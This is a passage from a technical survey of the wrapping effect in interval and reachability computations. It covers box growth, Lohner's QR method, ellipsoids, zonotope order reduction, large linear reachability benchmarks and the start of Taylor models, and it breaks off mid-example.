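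Neumaier's inequality for the individual errors also limits the horizon. If the error must stay below a tolerance e_max for K steps, then log q can be at most log(e_max/δ)/(K − 1). With rounding errors of δ = 10⁻¹⁶ and a tolerance of e_max = 1, q can be at most about 1.038 for a horizon of 1,000 steps and 1.00004 for a million. Neumaier's inequality is a lower bound on the error, unlike the bound from the earlier recursion, so the error in every variable must grow exponentially when q is above 1 and no u_i is zero.

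### An unstable system and its rounding errors

Wrapping also shortens the horizon for systems whose true uncertainty grows. Neumaier constructed a two-variable system with an unstable equilibrium. If x and y measure the distance from that equilibrium, then nearby states follow

x(k+1) = 6.2·x(k) − 3.8·y(k)

y(k+1) = 6.3·x(k) − 3.7·y(k)

to a good approximation. The eigenvalues of this matrix are 2 and 0.5, so the true uncertainty roughly doubles at each step. Without the minus signs, each row adds up to 10, so ρ(|A|) is 10 and the box grows about tenfold per step.

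Neumaier starts with x between 10⁻¹⁵ and 3·10⁻¹⁵ and with y known exactly. After 35 steps, every true state is still within 0.002 of the equilibrium. The box is more than one unit wide after 15 steps and about 10²⁰ units wide after 35.

Knowing the starting state exactly would not help much, because rounding errors also grow. A rounding error of 10⁻¹⁶ takes about 50 steps to reach a size of 1 under the true dynamics, but only about 16 in the box computation. Each extra decimal digit of precision adds more than three steps for the true system and one for the box. Neumaier used the example to argue that Taylor models need extra protection against wrapping, because their error intervals grow in the same way.

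The factor of 10 depends on the choice of axes. Along two slanted axes, one for each eigenvector, the same system doubles one coordinate and halves the other. A box with its sides along these axes would grow no faster than the true set.

### When boxes work well

If A has no negative entries, |A| equals A and the boxes are as tight as boxes can be. Many models of this kind describe amounts that move between places or groups, such as a pollutant in a chain of lakes or a population divided by age. Each amount at the next step is a sum of fractions of the present amounts, with nothing subtracted. Boxes are equally tight if replacing some variables by their negatives removes all the minus signs from the matrix.

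The braking car is a similar case. Increasing its present position or speed never reduces its position or speed at the next step, and braking harder reduces both. The furthest next position therefore comes from the furthest present position, the highest speed and the weakest braking. A real car can combine all three if it starts furthest ahead and fastest and brakes least, so the impossible pairs of position and speed in the box never determine a new bound. After one second the boxes give positions of 7 to 9.5 metres and speeds of 4.5 to 6.5 metres per second, and both ranges are exact.

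Boxes also stay bounded over any horizon if ρ(|A|) is below 1, even when new disturbances enter at every step. Revol distinguishes this case from ρ(|A|) = 1 and from values above 1, at which the widths can grow without limit. But a bounded box can still be much too wide. Suppose each step turns the state by 45 degrees, shrinks it by 30%, so that ρ(|A|) is 0.99, and then adds a new disturbance of width d to each variable. The true set settles at a width of 3.9·d along each axis, while the box settles at 99.5·d, about 25 times as wide.

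Friction in the system is no guarantee that ρ(|A|) is below 1. With friction of strength c, the pendulum's equations become x′ = y and y′ = −x − c·y. For a short step h, the rows of |A| are approximately (1, h) and (h, 1 − c·h), and its largest eigenvalue is about 1 + r·h, where

r = (√(c² + 4) − c)/2

This r is positive for every c, so the boxes grow exponentially no matter how strong the friction is. For c = 1, the true set shrinks at a rate of 0.5 per unit of time while the box grows at a rate of 0.62. After 20 units of time, the box is more than 200,000 times as wide as at the start.

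In some large problems, plain boxes work better than experience with smaller problems would suggest. *Algorithm for rigorous integration of Delay Differential Equations* (Szczelina and Zgliczyński, 2018) studies equations in which the rate of change depends on an earlier state as well as the present one. It proves that one of these, the Mackey–Glass equation, has two particular periodic solutions. The larger of the two proofs represented the solution's recent history by 769 numbers. The program tracked the initial set separately and used boxes only for the accumulated errors. Rotated boxes took more computing time and did not improve the results. Szczelina and Zgliczyński call this puzzling, because rotated boxes usually do better for ordinary differential equations. One possible reason is that most of the numbers only shift by one place at each step, as parts of the solution recede into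 the past, and a box follows such a shift without any excess.

### Wrapping in other computations

Lohner (2001), in *On the Ubiquity of the Wrapping Effect*, argued that wrapping is far more general than the rotating square suggests. For decades, most of the literature had discussed it in the setting of differential equations. Lohner's examples also include difference equations, other systems that evolve in steps, and automatic differentiation.

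A difference equation computes each number in a sequence from earlier ones. In the equation

x(k+1) = x(k) − x(k−1)

the sequence repeats every six steps, whatever the first two numbers are. In interval arithmetic, the width of each new interval is the sum of the previous two widths. If the first two intervals both have width 1, the widths are 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on, which are the Fibonacci numbers. After six steps the sequence is back at its first number, but the interval is 13 times as wide as it was. After 60 steps it is about 2.5 trillion times as wide. Nothing in this one-line loop looks like a rotation, though the pair (x(k), x(k−1)) does in fact circle the origin on an ellipse.

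Automatic differentiation computes the derivative of a long calculation along with its result. By the chain rule, this derivative is a product of matrices, one for each step. If the matrices have interval entries, multiplying them one after another produces the same growth as |A|^k.

Neumaier adds Gaussian elimination to the list. The steps of a linear system can be written one below the other as

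x(1) = A·x(0) + b, x(2) = A·x(1) + b, x(3) = A·x(2) + b, …

Together they form one large set of linear equations, and solving it from the top down is the same computation as running the system forward. The growth of the boxes then appears as the surprisingly wide bounds that Moore acknowledged in interval Gaussian elimination. According to Neumaier, the sizes and signs of the coefficients determine how much wrapping occurs in a nested calculation, and a complete analysis is possible only in simple, well-structured cases.

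## Moving coordinates: parallelepipeds, QR factorisation and ellipsoids

A program can avoid most wrapping by giving the box its own axes and moving them along with the system. It then stores the enclosure at step k as the set of all points

c(k) + B(k)·r, with r in the box r(k)

Here c(k) is the centre, the columns of the matrix B(k) are the directions of the axes, and r(k) is a box centred on zero. The set is a parallelepiped. The naive method of the last section is the special case where B(k) is always the identity matrix, so the axes never move.

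### The parallelepiped method

Suppose the system takes the linear step x(k+1) = A·x(k) + b, and the computation adds a new error that lies in a small box Z centred on zero. The program starts with B(0) equal to the identity matrix and repeats three operations:

1. It moves the centre: c(k+1) = A·c(k) + b.
2. It updates the matrix: B(k+1) = A·B(k).
3. It converts the new error into the new coordinates and adds it to the box: r(k+1) = r(k) + B(k+1)⁻¹·Z.

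The box r(k), which holds all the older uncertainty, does not change during the step, so it gains no excess. Only the small box Z is multiplied by a matrix and re-enclosed.

For a differential equation, Z contains rounding errors and the error from truncating a Taylor series. To bound the truncation error, a solver first finds a coarse box that is certain to contain the solution throughout the step, then uses this box to compute a tight enclosure at the end of the step. According to Zhang and Yap, all validated solvers appear to follow this two-stage pattern.

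The method works very well for Moore's rotating square. B(k) is a rotation there, and its inverse rotates back, so a new error box of width δ adds at most √2·δ to the width of r. If a full turn takes 1,000 steps, the new errors add at most 1,414·δ in total, which is about 10⁻¹³ for rounding errors of 10⁻¹⁶. Re-enclosing the square in an upright box at each step would make it 515 times as wide over the same turn.

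### Why the matrix becomes nearly singular

The method fails when the eigenvalues of A differ in size. In Neumaier's two-variable system, the eigenvalues are 2 and 0.5. Repeated multiplication by A turns almost every direction towards the eigenvector for 2, so the two edges of the parallelepiped line up. After ten steps they are parallel to within a ten-millionth of a radian. A parallelepiped this thin has to be made far longer to contain even a tiny square of new errors.

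The inverse of A has eigenvalues 0.5 and 2, so converting a new error into the moving coordinates at step k magnifies it by about 2^k. Converting it back with B(k) magnifies it by about 2^k again. The error therefore grows as 4^k, although the system itself only doubles errors at each step. In general, the error grows at each step by the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, unless the eigenvectors lie along the original axes. With eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.3, the computed error triples at each step even though the system damps every disturbance.

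The program soon can no longer compute a guaranteed inverse of B(k). Most systems have eigenvalues of different sizes, and Neher and colleagues call breakdown of this method "a rule rather than an exception".

### Lohner's QR method

Rudolf Lohner published a repair in his 1988 dissertation at Karlsruhe. It uses the QR factorisation, which writes a matrix as a product Q·R. Q is orthogonal, so its columns are perpendicular to one another and have length 1. R is upper triangular, meaning that all its entries below the diagonal are zero. At each step the program factorises A·B(k) = Q·R and sets

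B(k+1) = Q

r(k+1) = R·r(k) + Qᵀ·Z

The new set is a rotated box around the parallelepiped. Its first axis points along one edge, and each further axis is perpendicular to those before it. Lohner's program sorts the edges by length beforehand, so that the box lines up with the longest edge.

The inverse of an orthogonal matrix is its transpose Qᵀ, so B(k) can never become nearly singular, and a new error widens by at most a factor of √n. However, R now multiplies the old box, which brings back some wrapping. Because R is triangular, its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries, so removing the minus signs from its entries does not change the eigenvalues' sizes, and ρ(|R|) equals ρ(R). Nedialkov and Jackson (2001), in *Some Recent Advances in Validated Methods for IVP's for ODE's*, point out that the repeated factorisation is also a standard way to compute eigenvalues. If the eigenvalues of A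 all differ in size, ρ(|R|) tends to ρ(A) as the steps continue, so errors eventually grow at the system's own rate.

The table applies each method to Neumaier's matrix, supposing that every step adds an error of width 10⁻¹⁶ to both variables.

| Method | Long-run growth per step | Step at which the error exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes with fixed axes | 10 | 17 |
| Parallelepiped method | 4 | 24 |
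| Lohner's QR method | 2 | 51 |
| True effect of the errors | 2 | 51 |

Nedialkov and Jackson also derived a bound for any constant matrix A that is diagonalisable, which means that it has a full set of eigenvectors. Without disturbances, the bound as Revol states it is

w(k) ≤ cond(P)·ρ(A)^k·w(0)

where w(k) is the width at step k and P is the matrix of eigenvectors. The condition number cond(P) is the norm of P times the norm of its inverse. It is 1 if the eigenvectors are perpendicular and grows without limit as they become parallel. For a program that chooses one set of perpendicular axes at the start and keeps it, Revol derives the bound (cond(P)·ρ(A))^k·w(0), in which the condition number enters at every step. With cond(P) = 10 and ρ(A) = 0.9, Lohner's bound after 100 steps is 0.00027 times the initial width. The bound for fixed axes is about 10⁹⁵ times the initial width.

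A naive step multiplies a matrix by a box, which takes about n² operations, or K·n² over a horizon of K steps. Lohner's method multiplies and factorises whole matrices, so it takes on the order of K·n³ operations.

The theory covers little beyond this case. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs of equal magnitude, and if such a pair dominates, ρ(|R|) oscillates and can exceed ρ(A). In Nedialkov and Jackson's examples, the error was still usually not much larger than that of an ordinary solver without guarantees. Nedialkov, Jackson and Neher (2016) report in *On the Blunting Method in Verified Integration of ODEs* that they could not extend the analysis to nonlinear systems or to matrices that change over time, and they mention an example by Kühn on which the QR method fails badly.

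Nedialkov and colleagues examine a compromise by Martin Berz and Kyoko Makino called blunting, which keeps the slanted axes of the parallelepiped but tilts them apart so that they cannot line up. A number called the blunting factor sets the size of the tilt. In tests with five variables and distinct negative eigenvalues, blunting was consistently worse than QR. In a three-variable test with a dominant complex pair, it was substantially better when the factor was small. They found neither method clearly better overall, and nobody has a reliable rule for choosing the factor.

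### Seven methods on larger matrices

Revol tested these ideas with more variables in *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect*. The tests used random matrices for systems of 10 or 100 variables. All had ρ(A) below 1 and ρ(|A|) above 1, so the true states settle while plain boxes grow without bound. Some matrices had large condition numbers, and some were badly scaled, with entries that differed by up to ten orders of magnitude.

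Three of the seven methods used fixed perpendicular axes. One took them from a single QR factorisation of A, and the other two from its singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the perpendicular directions that a matrix stretches most and least. Another method searched for a power k at which ρ(|A^k|) falls below 1, then computed only every k-th state. Revol also tested affine arithmetic.

| Method | 10 variables | 100 variables | Seconds, 100 variables |
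|---|---|---|---|
| Naive boxes | diverges | diverges | 0.014–0.016 |
| Fixed axes from QR | diverges | diverges | 0.036–0.158 |
| Fixed axes from SVD (two versions) | diverges | diverges | 0.039–0.064 |
| Lohner's QR method | diverges | diverges | 0.061–0.080 |
| Every k-th state | converges | converges | 0.005–0.007 |
| Affine arithmetic | converges | diverges later | 71–77 |

The divergence became obvious after 30 to 50 steps. Computing every k-th state was the fastest method and the only one that still worked at 100 variables. However, it requires A to be the same at every step, and Revol calls it ad hoc.

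Revol recommends the naive method for well-scaled matrices with small condition numbers, because moving the axes brought no benefit. Lohner's method was better when the condition number was large. Fixed axes from the SVD helped with badly scaled matrices, mainly in the first steps, while fixed axes from a single QR factorisation had no clear advantage in any case. At 100 variables, Lohner's method took only four to six times as long as the naive one, much less than the operation counts suggest. Revol generally advises rescaling the matrix and then running both methods.

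Lohner's method diverged, which is surprising because Nedialkov and Jackson's bound shrinks whenever ρ(A) is below 1. Revol attributes part of the loss in the methods that change coordinates to their extra interval products, each of which adds some width. Another possible cause is that Revol's formulas factorise R(k)·Q(k) at each step, whereas Neher and colleagues describe Lohner's method as factorising A·Q(k). If the eigenvalues differ in size, the matrices Q(k) in Revol's version approach the identity matrix, apart from signs. The axes then return to their original directions, and the widths again grow by a factor of ρ(|A|) per step. If the test program used these formulas, its results are weak evidence against Lohner's method.

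The derivatives of a nonlinear system vary over the set, so the program has to multiply by a matrix of intervals, and it can choose its axes only from the midpoints. In a preliminary experiment, Revol gave the entries of such a matrix a relative uncertainty of a thousandth, and in fewer than five steps the enclosure became several million times wider than with exact entries.

### Two runs of AWA

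Lohner implemented his method in the program AWA, which Fazal and Neumaier, in *Error bounds for initial value problems by optimization*, count among the historically most important packages for this task. Neumaier asked Lohner for test results on two small problems, and Neumaier's paper reports the runs Lohner supplied.

One problem was the stable linear system

x′ = x − 3y, y′ = 3x − 9y

which starts at (1, −1) and settles at (1.5, 0.5). With a step of 0.0625, AWA's intervals were at most 4·10⁻¹⁴ wide at t = 10 and had not widened by t = 1,000, after 16,000 steps. Plain boxes would have widened by about 9% per step, or a millionfold by t = 10. When AWA chose its own step sizes, the intervals grew very slowly and were about 5·10⁻⁹ wide at t = 1,000,000.

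The other problem was a nonlinear system with an unstable equilibrium at (0, 1). Near that point it behaves like the matrix with eigenvalues 2 and 0.5, but its orbits are periodic, so the state stays bounded. Lohner started it at y = 1 with two values of x.

| Starting x | Last time with an error below 0.01 | Breakdown | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁻¹⁶ (about 0.000015) | 30.7, after about 1 period | 33.9 | 1,566 |
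| 2⁻⁸ (about 0.004) | 318.3, after about 20.5 periods | 322.1 | 9,943 |

When AWA broke down in each run, the interval for x was about 400 wide, while the true x stays between about −2.1 and 2.1. Each orbit repeatedly passes close to the unstable point, and each pass stretches the enclosure. In both runs the enclosure had grown to include the unstable point before AWA broke down. From then on it contained states that leave the point in opposite directions, which no small parallelepiped can hold. Starting 256 times further from the unstable point made the horizon only about ten times longer.

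Neumaier also describes a theorem by Eijgenraam about an algorithm similar to Lohner's. With exact arithmetic and under natural conditions, the algorithm can enclose a set of trajectories for any given length of time, provided the starting set is small enough for that length.

### Ellipsoids

An ellipsoid is the set of points c + B·u, where u is any vector of length at most 1. A linear step x ↦ A·x + b maps it exactly to another ellipsoid, with centre A·c + b and matrix A·B. This holds for every matrix A, so a rotation causes no wrapping.

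Ellipsoids lose accuracy when they have to enclose a set of another shape. The smallest ball around an n-dimensional cube with side length w has radius √n·w/2, so it is √n times as wide as the cube along each axis. Fazal and Neumaier's method incurs this loss at the start because its initial sets are boxes. With 100 variables, the first ellipsoid is ten times as wide as the box along every axis.

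Disturbances add over-approximation error at every step, because the sum of two ellipsoids is generally not an ellipsoid and must be enclosed in a larger one. Suppose the current set is a ball of radius 1 and a disturbance can move the first variable by up to 0.1 either way. The true set then reaches 1.1 along the first axis but still only 1 along the others. An enclosing ellipsoid that reaches exactly 1.1 along the first axis must reach at least 1.049 along all the others. To stay within 1.005 along those, it must reach at least 1.42 along the first. If the disturbance can instead move each of the n variables independently by up to d, the smallest ball around the result has radius 1 + √n·d, while the true set reaches only 1 + d along each axis.

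Felix Chernousko and Alexander Kurzhanski developed ellipsoidal methods for reachability, though Fazal and Neumaier note that Chernousko's did not account for numerical integration errors. Fazal and Neumaier's own method lets the ellipsoid's axes follow the system and uses optimisation to bound how fast its size can grow. The matrix that defines the axes can become nearly singular here too, so they add a correction term and choose its strength by hand for each problem. They report that the better bounds make up for the initial loss except in the simplest problems. Their prototype uses a heuristic search that could miss the worst case, so its bounds are not yet fully guaranteed.

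## Zonotopes: exact linear steps and the price of a bounded description

Unlike ellipsoids, zonotopes allow both linear steps and added disturbances without error. A zonotope is the set of all points

c + β₁·g₁ + β₂·g₂ + … + β_p·g_p, with every β between −1 and 1

where c is the centre and the vectors g₁ to g_p are the generators. To draw one in the plane, sweep the centre back and forth along the first generator, which gives a line segment. Sweeping the segment along the second generator gives a parallelogram, and sweeping the parallelogram along a third gives a hexagon. A box is a zonotope with n generators parallel to the axes, and a parallelepiped has n generators in other directions.

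A linear step multiplies the centre and each generator by the matrix A, which takes about p·n² multiplications. Adding a disturbance requires the Minkowski sum of two sets, which is the set of all sums of a point from one and a point from the other. For zonotopes, the program adds the two centres and joins the two lists of generators, which takes almost no computation.

### Three steps of a rotation

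Suppose the state rotates 45 degrees clockwise at each step. It starts in the square where x and y lie between −1 and 1, and after each rotation a disturbance changes each variable by up to 0.1 in either direction. The square has the generators (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the disturbance has (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1).

After one step the generators are (0.707, −0.707), (0.707, 0.707), (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1). In the second step the first two become (0, −1) and (1, 0), the two from the old disturbance become (0.071, −0.071) and (0.071, 0.071), and the new disturbance adds two more. The third step rotates all six and adds another two.

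The set's reach along an axis, measured from the centre, is the sum of the absolute values of its generators' entries for that axis. After three steps, the original square contributes 1.414 to this sum, and the three disturbances contribute 0.1, 0.141 and 0.1. The table compares the set's reach with that of a box refitted at every step.

| Step | Generators | Reach of the zonotope | Reach of the box |
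|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.514 | 1.514 |
| 2 | 6 | 1.241 | 2.241 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.756 | 3.270 |
| 8 (a full turn) | 18 | 1.966 | 19.6 |

Apart from rounding, the zonotope is the true reachable set at every step.

### Affine arithmetic

Affine arithmetic applies the same idea inside a formula. It writes an uncertain quantity as x = x₀ + x₁·ε₁ + x₂·ε₂ + …, where each symbol ε lies between −1 and 1. Quantities that depend on the same source of uncertainty share its symbol, so all the terms in x − x cancel and the result is exactly 0. When all n state variables have this form, the coefficients of each symbol form one generator, and the joint range of the variables is a zonotope.

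Multiplication produces products of symbols, which the program replaces with a new symbol scaled to cover them. For the logistic map with μ = 2 and x = 0.5 + 0.05·ε₁, the terms in ε₁ cancel, and 2x(1 − x) becomes 0.5 + 0.005·ε₂. The interval shrinks to a tenth of its width, whereas plain interval arithmetic doubled it. After another step it is 0.0001 wide.

### Cutting the number of generators

If every step adds n generators, the zonotope has n·(k + 1) generators after k steps, and the total work grows with the square of the horizon. For 100 variables and a million steps, the final zonotope would take ten billion numbers to store. Nonlinear systems add generators even without disturbances, because a program usually replaces the dynamics at each step with a linear approximation and adds a small box that covers the difference.

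Programs therefore limit the order of the zonotope, which is the number of generators divided by n. When the order exceeds the limit, they replace the zonotope with a slightly larger one that has fewer generators. This order reduction reintroduces over-approximation error unless it merges only parallel generators, and later steps can magnify that error.

The most common method, Antoine Girard's, finds the generators that are short or nearly parallel to an axis, encloses them in a box, which fits them well, and keeps the rest. If a program reduces the rotation example to four generators after step 3, it keeps the two long ones and replaces the other six with (0.341, 0) and (0, 0.341). The reach along the axes stays exactly 1.756, but the set extends 0.1 too far along the diagonals. The next step turns the diagonals onto the axes, so the computed reach along the axes becomes 1.583 instead of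 1.483.

Joseph Scott's method absorbs surplus generators into others. It chooses n generators that together span the whole space and writes each surplus generator as a combination of them, with coefficients v₁ to v_n. Absorbing one surplus generator multiplies the length of the i-th chosen generator by 1 + |vᵢ|. The over-approximation is loose if the chosen generators are nearly parallel, which is also why the parallelepiped method broke down. With (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), the surplus generator (0, 0.1) has coefficients −1 and 1, so both lengths double. The reach along the first axis grows from 2 to 4, even though the surplus generator does not extend along that axis.

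### Choosing between boxing and absorption

The best choice depends on what the system does next. Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner (2026), in *RAZeR*, measure the cost of boxing a generator g before a step with matrix M as

‖|M||g|‖₁ − ‖Mg‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. By the |A| law, the first term is the total reach over all axes if the program boxes g before the step. The second term is the reach if it leaves g alone. For the 45-degree turn and g = (0.1, 0.1), the two terms are 0.283 and 0.141, so boxing costs 0.141. Boxing (0.1, 0) costs nothing because it already lies along an axis. For absorption, the first term becomes ‖|MG*||v|‖₁, where G* is the matrix of the chosen generators and v lists the coefficients.

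For each surplus generator, their method, RAZeR, compares the excess added by absorbing it with the excess added by boxing it, and chooses the smaller. Any choice gives a valid enclosure, so a bad prediction of M only makes the result looser. A program can also replace M with the directions that define the unsafe region, which keeps the excess small where it could make the proof fail.

Krsmanović and colleagues tested RAZeR against four established methods on eleven nonlinear scenarios, taken from earlier research and from ARCH-COMP, a competition for reachability tools. They limited the order to 3, 5, 10 or 20. In almost all scenarios, RAZeR's final sets were substantially tighter than those of the best established method, and it took only 10% longer on average. Krsmanović and colleagues suspect that the program predicted the next matrix badly in the exceptions, the benchmarks ROBE and JET.

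Some runs with the established methods ended in a set explosion, in which the enclosure grows until the analysis fails. The linear approximation creates this risk because its error grows roughly with the square of the set's width, as it does for centred forms. Excess from order reduction can push the width past the threshold at which growth accelerates, so the choice of reduction method can decide whether an analysis finishes.

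### How growth depends on the number of generators kept

A choice that looks best for one step can be bad over a long horizon. In *Rigorously Computed Orbits of Dynamical Systems without the Wrapping Effect*, Kühn (1998) considered a program that keeps two blocks of n generators and always boxes the smaller one together with the new errors. On average, this program boxes each block every second step, and the excess grows exponentially.

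Kühn's alternative, the cascade reduction, rarely boxes large sets. With two blocks, all new errors go into the first, and the program boxes only that block while it is smaller than the second. Once the first block is as large as the second, the program boxes both into one and starts again with an empty first block. With more blocks, the same procedure runs at several levels, and the program boxes the largest block least often.

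For a program that keeps m blocks, and so a zonotope of order m, Kühn proved that the excess after k steps is at most

δ·c₁·exp(c₂·k^(1/m))

where δ bounds the new error at each step and c₁ and c₂ do not depend on k. With m = 1 this is ordinary exponential growth. With m = 3, a horizon eight times as long only doubles the exponent. The computing time per step and the storage grow in proportion to m, and Kühn found values from 3 to 15 typical.

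The theorem assumes that no sequence of steps stretches distances by more than a fixed factor, which excludes unstable systems. It also takes δ as given, but in a nonlinear system the new errors grow with the set. Kühn did not know whether the result holds for the version of the algorithm that accounts for rounding. RAZeR has no comparable guarantee for long horizons because its proofs cover only the validity of the enclosure and the cost one step ahead.

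Kühn tested the cascade on a repeating sequence of six linear maps in the plane, which shear and stretch the state and then undo each change. Every six steps, the state returns to where it started, but the rectangle from Lohner's QR method doubles in size, so after 1,000 steps it is about 10⁵⁰ times too large. In the cascade test, Kühn added an error of 10⁻¹⁰ at each step, and with m = 10 the enclosure grew by only that amount per step, the least possible. For the Hénon map, a nonlinear system with two variables, m = 15 allowed more than 33,000 steps. For the Lorenz equations, a chaotic model with three variables, adding blocks soon stopped helping because the remaining growth came from the system's own instability.

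### Keeping the initial set and the disturbances apart

For a linear system whose matrix never changes, a program can avoid wrapping altogether. Le Guernic, Girard and Maler (2006), in *Efficient Computation of Reachable Sets of Linear Time-Invariant Systems with Inputs*, traced the problem to the alternation of two operations. Adding a disturbance makes the description longer, so the program simplifies it, and the next linear step then magnifies the error from the simplification. Their algorithm keeps the two operations apart. If U is the set of possible disturbances, it computes three sequences of sets:

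X(k+1) = A·X(k), starting from X(0) = R(0)

V(k+1) = A·V(k), starting from V(0) = U

S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ V(k), starting from S(0) = {0}

The reachable set is R(k) = X(k) ⊕ S(k), where ⊕ is the Minkowski sum. The matrix acts only on X and V, whose descriptions never get longer, so the program never has to simplify them. The description of S does get longer, but no matrix multiplies S, so the errors from simplifying it add up without being multiplied at each step.

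If the program stores S as a box and encloses X in a box only for the output, the result is the smallest box around the true reachable set, because the smallest box around a sum is the sum of the smallest boxes. In the rotation example, X contributes 1.414 after three steps and the boxes around V contribute 0.1, 0.141 and 0.1, for a total of 1.756, which is the exact reach.

The algorithm works only if A and U are the same at every step. A disturbance that entered j steps ago then contributes A^j·U, and the same set V(j) can be used whenever the disturbance entered. If A changed from step to step, each past disturbance would need its own set, and the program would have to update all of them at every step.

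The running time is proportional to K·n³. Le Guernic and colleagues computed 100 steps for 200 variables in 131 seconds with 3.7 megabytes of memory. Storing every generator instead took 136 seconds and 133 megabytes. A program that stores polytopes by their corners could not do this, because 100 steps can produce more than 10²⁰ corners with only ten variables.

### Refining to any chosen error

For differential equations, the user still has to choose the time step, the accuracy of the matrix calculations and the order of the zonotope. Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and Althoff (2020) automated these choices in *Adaptive Parameter Tuning for Reachability Analysis of Linear Systems* and proved that their algorithm keeps the total error, excluding floating-point errors, below any bound the user sets. The proof requires the algorithm to be free to skip order reduction at any step, so the error is bounded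 but the length of the zonotope's description is not.

The fully automatic method that Wetzlinger and colleagues published in 2022 bounds the Hausdorff distance between the computed set and the true set. Some errors, such as the allowance for curved trajectories within a step, affect only that step. Errors in the effect of the disturbances, including those from order reduction, accumulate from step to step. The method limits their total to an amount that grows in proportion to the elapsed time, and it halves the time step until the errors are within the limit. For a small electrical circuit, reducing the error bound from 0.04 to 0.01 roughly doubled the computing time, from 0.26 to 0.55 seconds.

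By tightening the error bound as needed, the program proved or disproved safety for all ten competition benchmarks tested, which had 48 to 1,000 variables. The slowest, an unsafe version of a space station module with 270 variables, took 191 seconds. In another test, the program took 64 seconds to prove that a car following a planned path would avoid six other vehicles.

Proving a violation is harder in high dimension. To obtain an inner approximation of a given accuracy with n variables, the program has to make the enclosure √n times as accurate, which is a factor of about 32 for 1,000 variables. The method also cannot prove a violation if any variable has no uncertainty, because the inner approximation is then empty.

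### Linear systems with up to a billion variables

*Numerical Verification of Affine Systems with up to a Billion Dimensions* (Bak, Tran and Johnson, 2018) reports that the best tools of 2011 could handle linear systems with about a hundred variables. Later methods handled much larger systems by computing sets in only a few dimensions.

*Reach Set Approximation through Decomposition with Low-dimensional Sets and High-dimensional Matrices* (Bogomolov, Forets and colleagues, 2018) divides the variables into pairs. It computes the powers of the full matrix, which ordinary software can do for tens of thousands of variables, but stores a separate two-dimensional set for each pair. In the plane, a polygon with on the order of 1/√ε edges can approximate any convex set to within a relative error of ε. In n dimensions, the number of faces needed grows exponentially with n.

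Using a separate set for each pair of variables loses the relationships between variables in different pairs. If the set of disturbances is constant, this loss does not compound, because the method computes each step from the initial set, much as Le Guernic and colleagues do. For a stable system, the error bound stays finite over any horizon. But the bound includes the number of pairs multiplied by the sum of their widths, so it can grow with the square of n.

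The actual excess was usually modest. On the models that the established tool SpaceEx could also handle, the new bounds were at most 22% wider than SpaceEx's, except on one model where they were 82% wider. On another, they were tighter. The largest test was a model of an electrical circuit with 10,913 variables. Bogomolov and colleagues proved limits on two of these variables in less than seven minutes, but they stopped the attempt to enclose all of them when it had not finished after 100,000 seconds (about 28 hours). In continuous time, the method also failed to verify two properties that combined half or all of a model's variables.

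Bak and colleagues reduce the problem further. In a linear system without disturbances, the state at time t is e^(At)·x(0), where e^(At) is a matrix called the matrix exponential. For a million variables, that matrix would fill eight terabytes. But if the starting states vary in only i independent directions and safety depends on only o outputs, the check needs only an o × i matrix, which gives the effect of each starting direction on each output. The program can compute this smaller matrix with i ordinary simulations, one for each starting direction, or with o simulations of the transposed system, which trace each output back to the starting values. It uses whichever method needs fewer simulations.

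Their largest example is a cube of material in which heat spreads from one edge. A grid of 1,000 points in each direction gives a billion temperatures. The computation took over 13 hours according to the paper's results table, or about 30 according to its text. Only the initial temperature of the heated region was uncertain, and only the temperature at the centre mattered as an output. The reachable set at each moment was therefore a line segment in a billion-dimensional space, which is a zonotope with one generator. Another test, with far more uncertainty, combined 2.7 million copies of a helicopter model and took 79 minutes. It had 76 million variables in total and eight uncertain starting values per helicopter. But the helicopters did not affect one another, and the test checked only an average over all of them.

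These results are weaker than the guarantees of interval methods because the program uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic, checks safety only at the end of each time step and allows no time-varying disturbances. Bak and colleagues chose this approach because validated methods often fail on large systems as over-approximation error accumulates.

They give an example of how loose a valid bound can be. To simulate the heat model, their program approximates the motion within a much smaller space of a few hundred or thousand dimensions. For the version with a million variables, the standard bound on the approximation error, calculated in advance, was 10^16,182,319, even if the smaller space had all million dimensions. This bound is vacuous, meaning it is valid but too loose to rule anything out. A newer bound, which uses results from the computation itself, was 5.8·10⁻⁷ with only 544 dimensions.

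### Why nonlinear systems are harder

All these methods depend on superposition, the property that the combined effect of several causes is the sum of their separate effects. Superposition lets a program follow the initial set and the disturbances separately, or simulate one starting direction at a time. It fails when the step is nonlinear. For example, if x(k+1) = x(k)² and the state is a + b, the result is a² + b² + 2ab, and the last term depends on both causes. The program must therefore carry a single combined set through every step, simplify it and multiply it again, which is how wrapping begins.

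The largest examples also depend on sparsity, meaning that most entries of A are zero. In the heat model, each temperature depends directly only on itself and its six neighbours. Nonlinear equations can be just as sparse, but their sparsity doesn't let a program ignore most of the variables. In a linear system, the effect of a starting value on an output is a fixed number that one simulation can find, whereas in a nonlinear system that effect depends on the values of other variables along the way. The program therefore needs bounds on every variable that can influence the output before the horizon. If the variables form a connected network, that can include all of them once the horizon is long enough.

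In 2018, Bak and colleagues put the limit for Flow*, a leading tool for nonlinear systems, at around ten variables. Shape is a further difficulty, because a zonotope is convex with flat faces and a nonlinear step can bend a set. For example, the step that leaves x unchanged and adds x² to y turns the straight segment from (−1, 0) to (1, 0) into an arc from (−1, 1) through (0, 0) to (1, 1). Every zonotope that contains the arc also contains the point (0, 1), which is far from any reachable state, and adding generators cannot exclude it.

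## Taylor models and polynomial zonotopes: enclosing curved sets

A polynomial can describe that arc exactly, as the set of points (a, a²) with a between −1 and 1. Taylor models apply the same idea to nonlinear systems by expressing each state variable as a polynomial in the uncertain starting values, plus an interval that bounds the polynomial's error.

More precisely, a Taylor model of degree d for a function f on a box of inputs is a polynomial p of degree at most d together with an interval I, the remainder, such that

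f(x) − p(x) lies in I for every x in the box

Neumaier traces the idea to Oscar Lanford's computer-assisted proofs around 1980 and to a detailed account by Eckmann, Koch and Wittwer in 1984. Martin Berz and Kyoko Makino developed it independently in the 1990s and gave it its present name. Their program, COSY Infinity, was designed for the physics of particle beams.

### Multiplying two Taylor models

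Neher and colleagues work through the product e^x·cos x for x between −ln 2 and ln 2 (about ±0.693). Taylor models of degree 2 for the two factors are

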